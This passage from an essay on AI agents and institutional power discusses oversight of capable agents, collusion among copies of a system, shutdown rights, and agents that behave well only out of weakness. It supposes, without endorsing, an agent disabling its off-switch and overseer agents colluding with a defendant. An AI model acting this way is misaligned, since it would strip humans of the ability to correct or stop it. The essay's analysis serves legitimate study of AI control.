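Institutions might make a program and a villager more equal in power, though they can't give the program hunger or a human childhood. Just as the widow needed a state stronger than the prizefighter, humans would need an authority stronger than any artificial agent that might break the law. As the agents became more capable, that authority would probably need artificial agents of its own to find out what the others were doing and stop any that broke the law.

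Adding more agents would not be enough. Salib and Goldstein note that if copies of a system have identical goals and can coordinate, they are best described as a single decision-maker. A court would therefore be useless if its judges and bailiffs were copies of the defendant. The authority would need agents that didn't share the defendant's goals, and people would need a way to tell whether those agents had begun to collude.

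Individuals might also have agents to represent them. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents could change the balance of power among people. A consumer's agent could spot deceptive prices and negotiate with a company, but the consumer may still be at a disadvantage if the company has better agents or more of them. A villager's agent could likewise explain a superior being's plan for the valley and point out its flaws. He would have to trust the agent, though, much as the infant had to trust her guardian. Sharp and colleagues expect people with the fewest alternatives to depend on agents most, so a bad or disloyal one would hurt them most.

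Humans might also keep the power to shut agents down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes using rights-balancing and due process to reconcile that power with rights for AI. Courts imprison people who have rights, after a fair hearing, so an AI could have rights and still be subject to shutdown. A hearing would protect the agent from arbitrary treatment, and the switch would protect humans as long as it worked. But a much more capable agent might be able to disable the switch, and humans would then depend on the agent choosing not to.

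If the gap in capability between humans and artificial agents keeps growing, institutions will eventually depend on how people design those agents. At least some of the strongest agents would have to support the institutions even when they could do better by ignoring them. People would have to build in that commitment and test it while they could still correct a failure. A weak agent may behave well only because it is weak, so the tests would have to distinguish commitment from caution, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

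Some people would rather avoid creating artificial persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, and that many organisations have endorsed a declaration that developers should not design systems that deserve it. They think that refusing to recognise a person doesn't remove its claims, so the question is whether to create such persons at all. If developers built these agents without making them persons, humans would owe them much less. But if developers did this by leaving out the sense of justice, the agents would also lack what might have stopped them from taking the grain.
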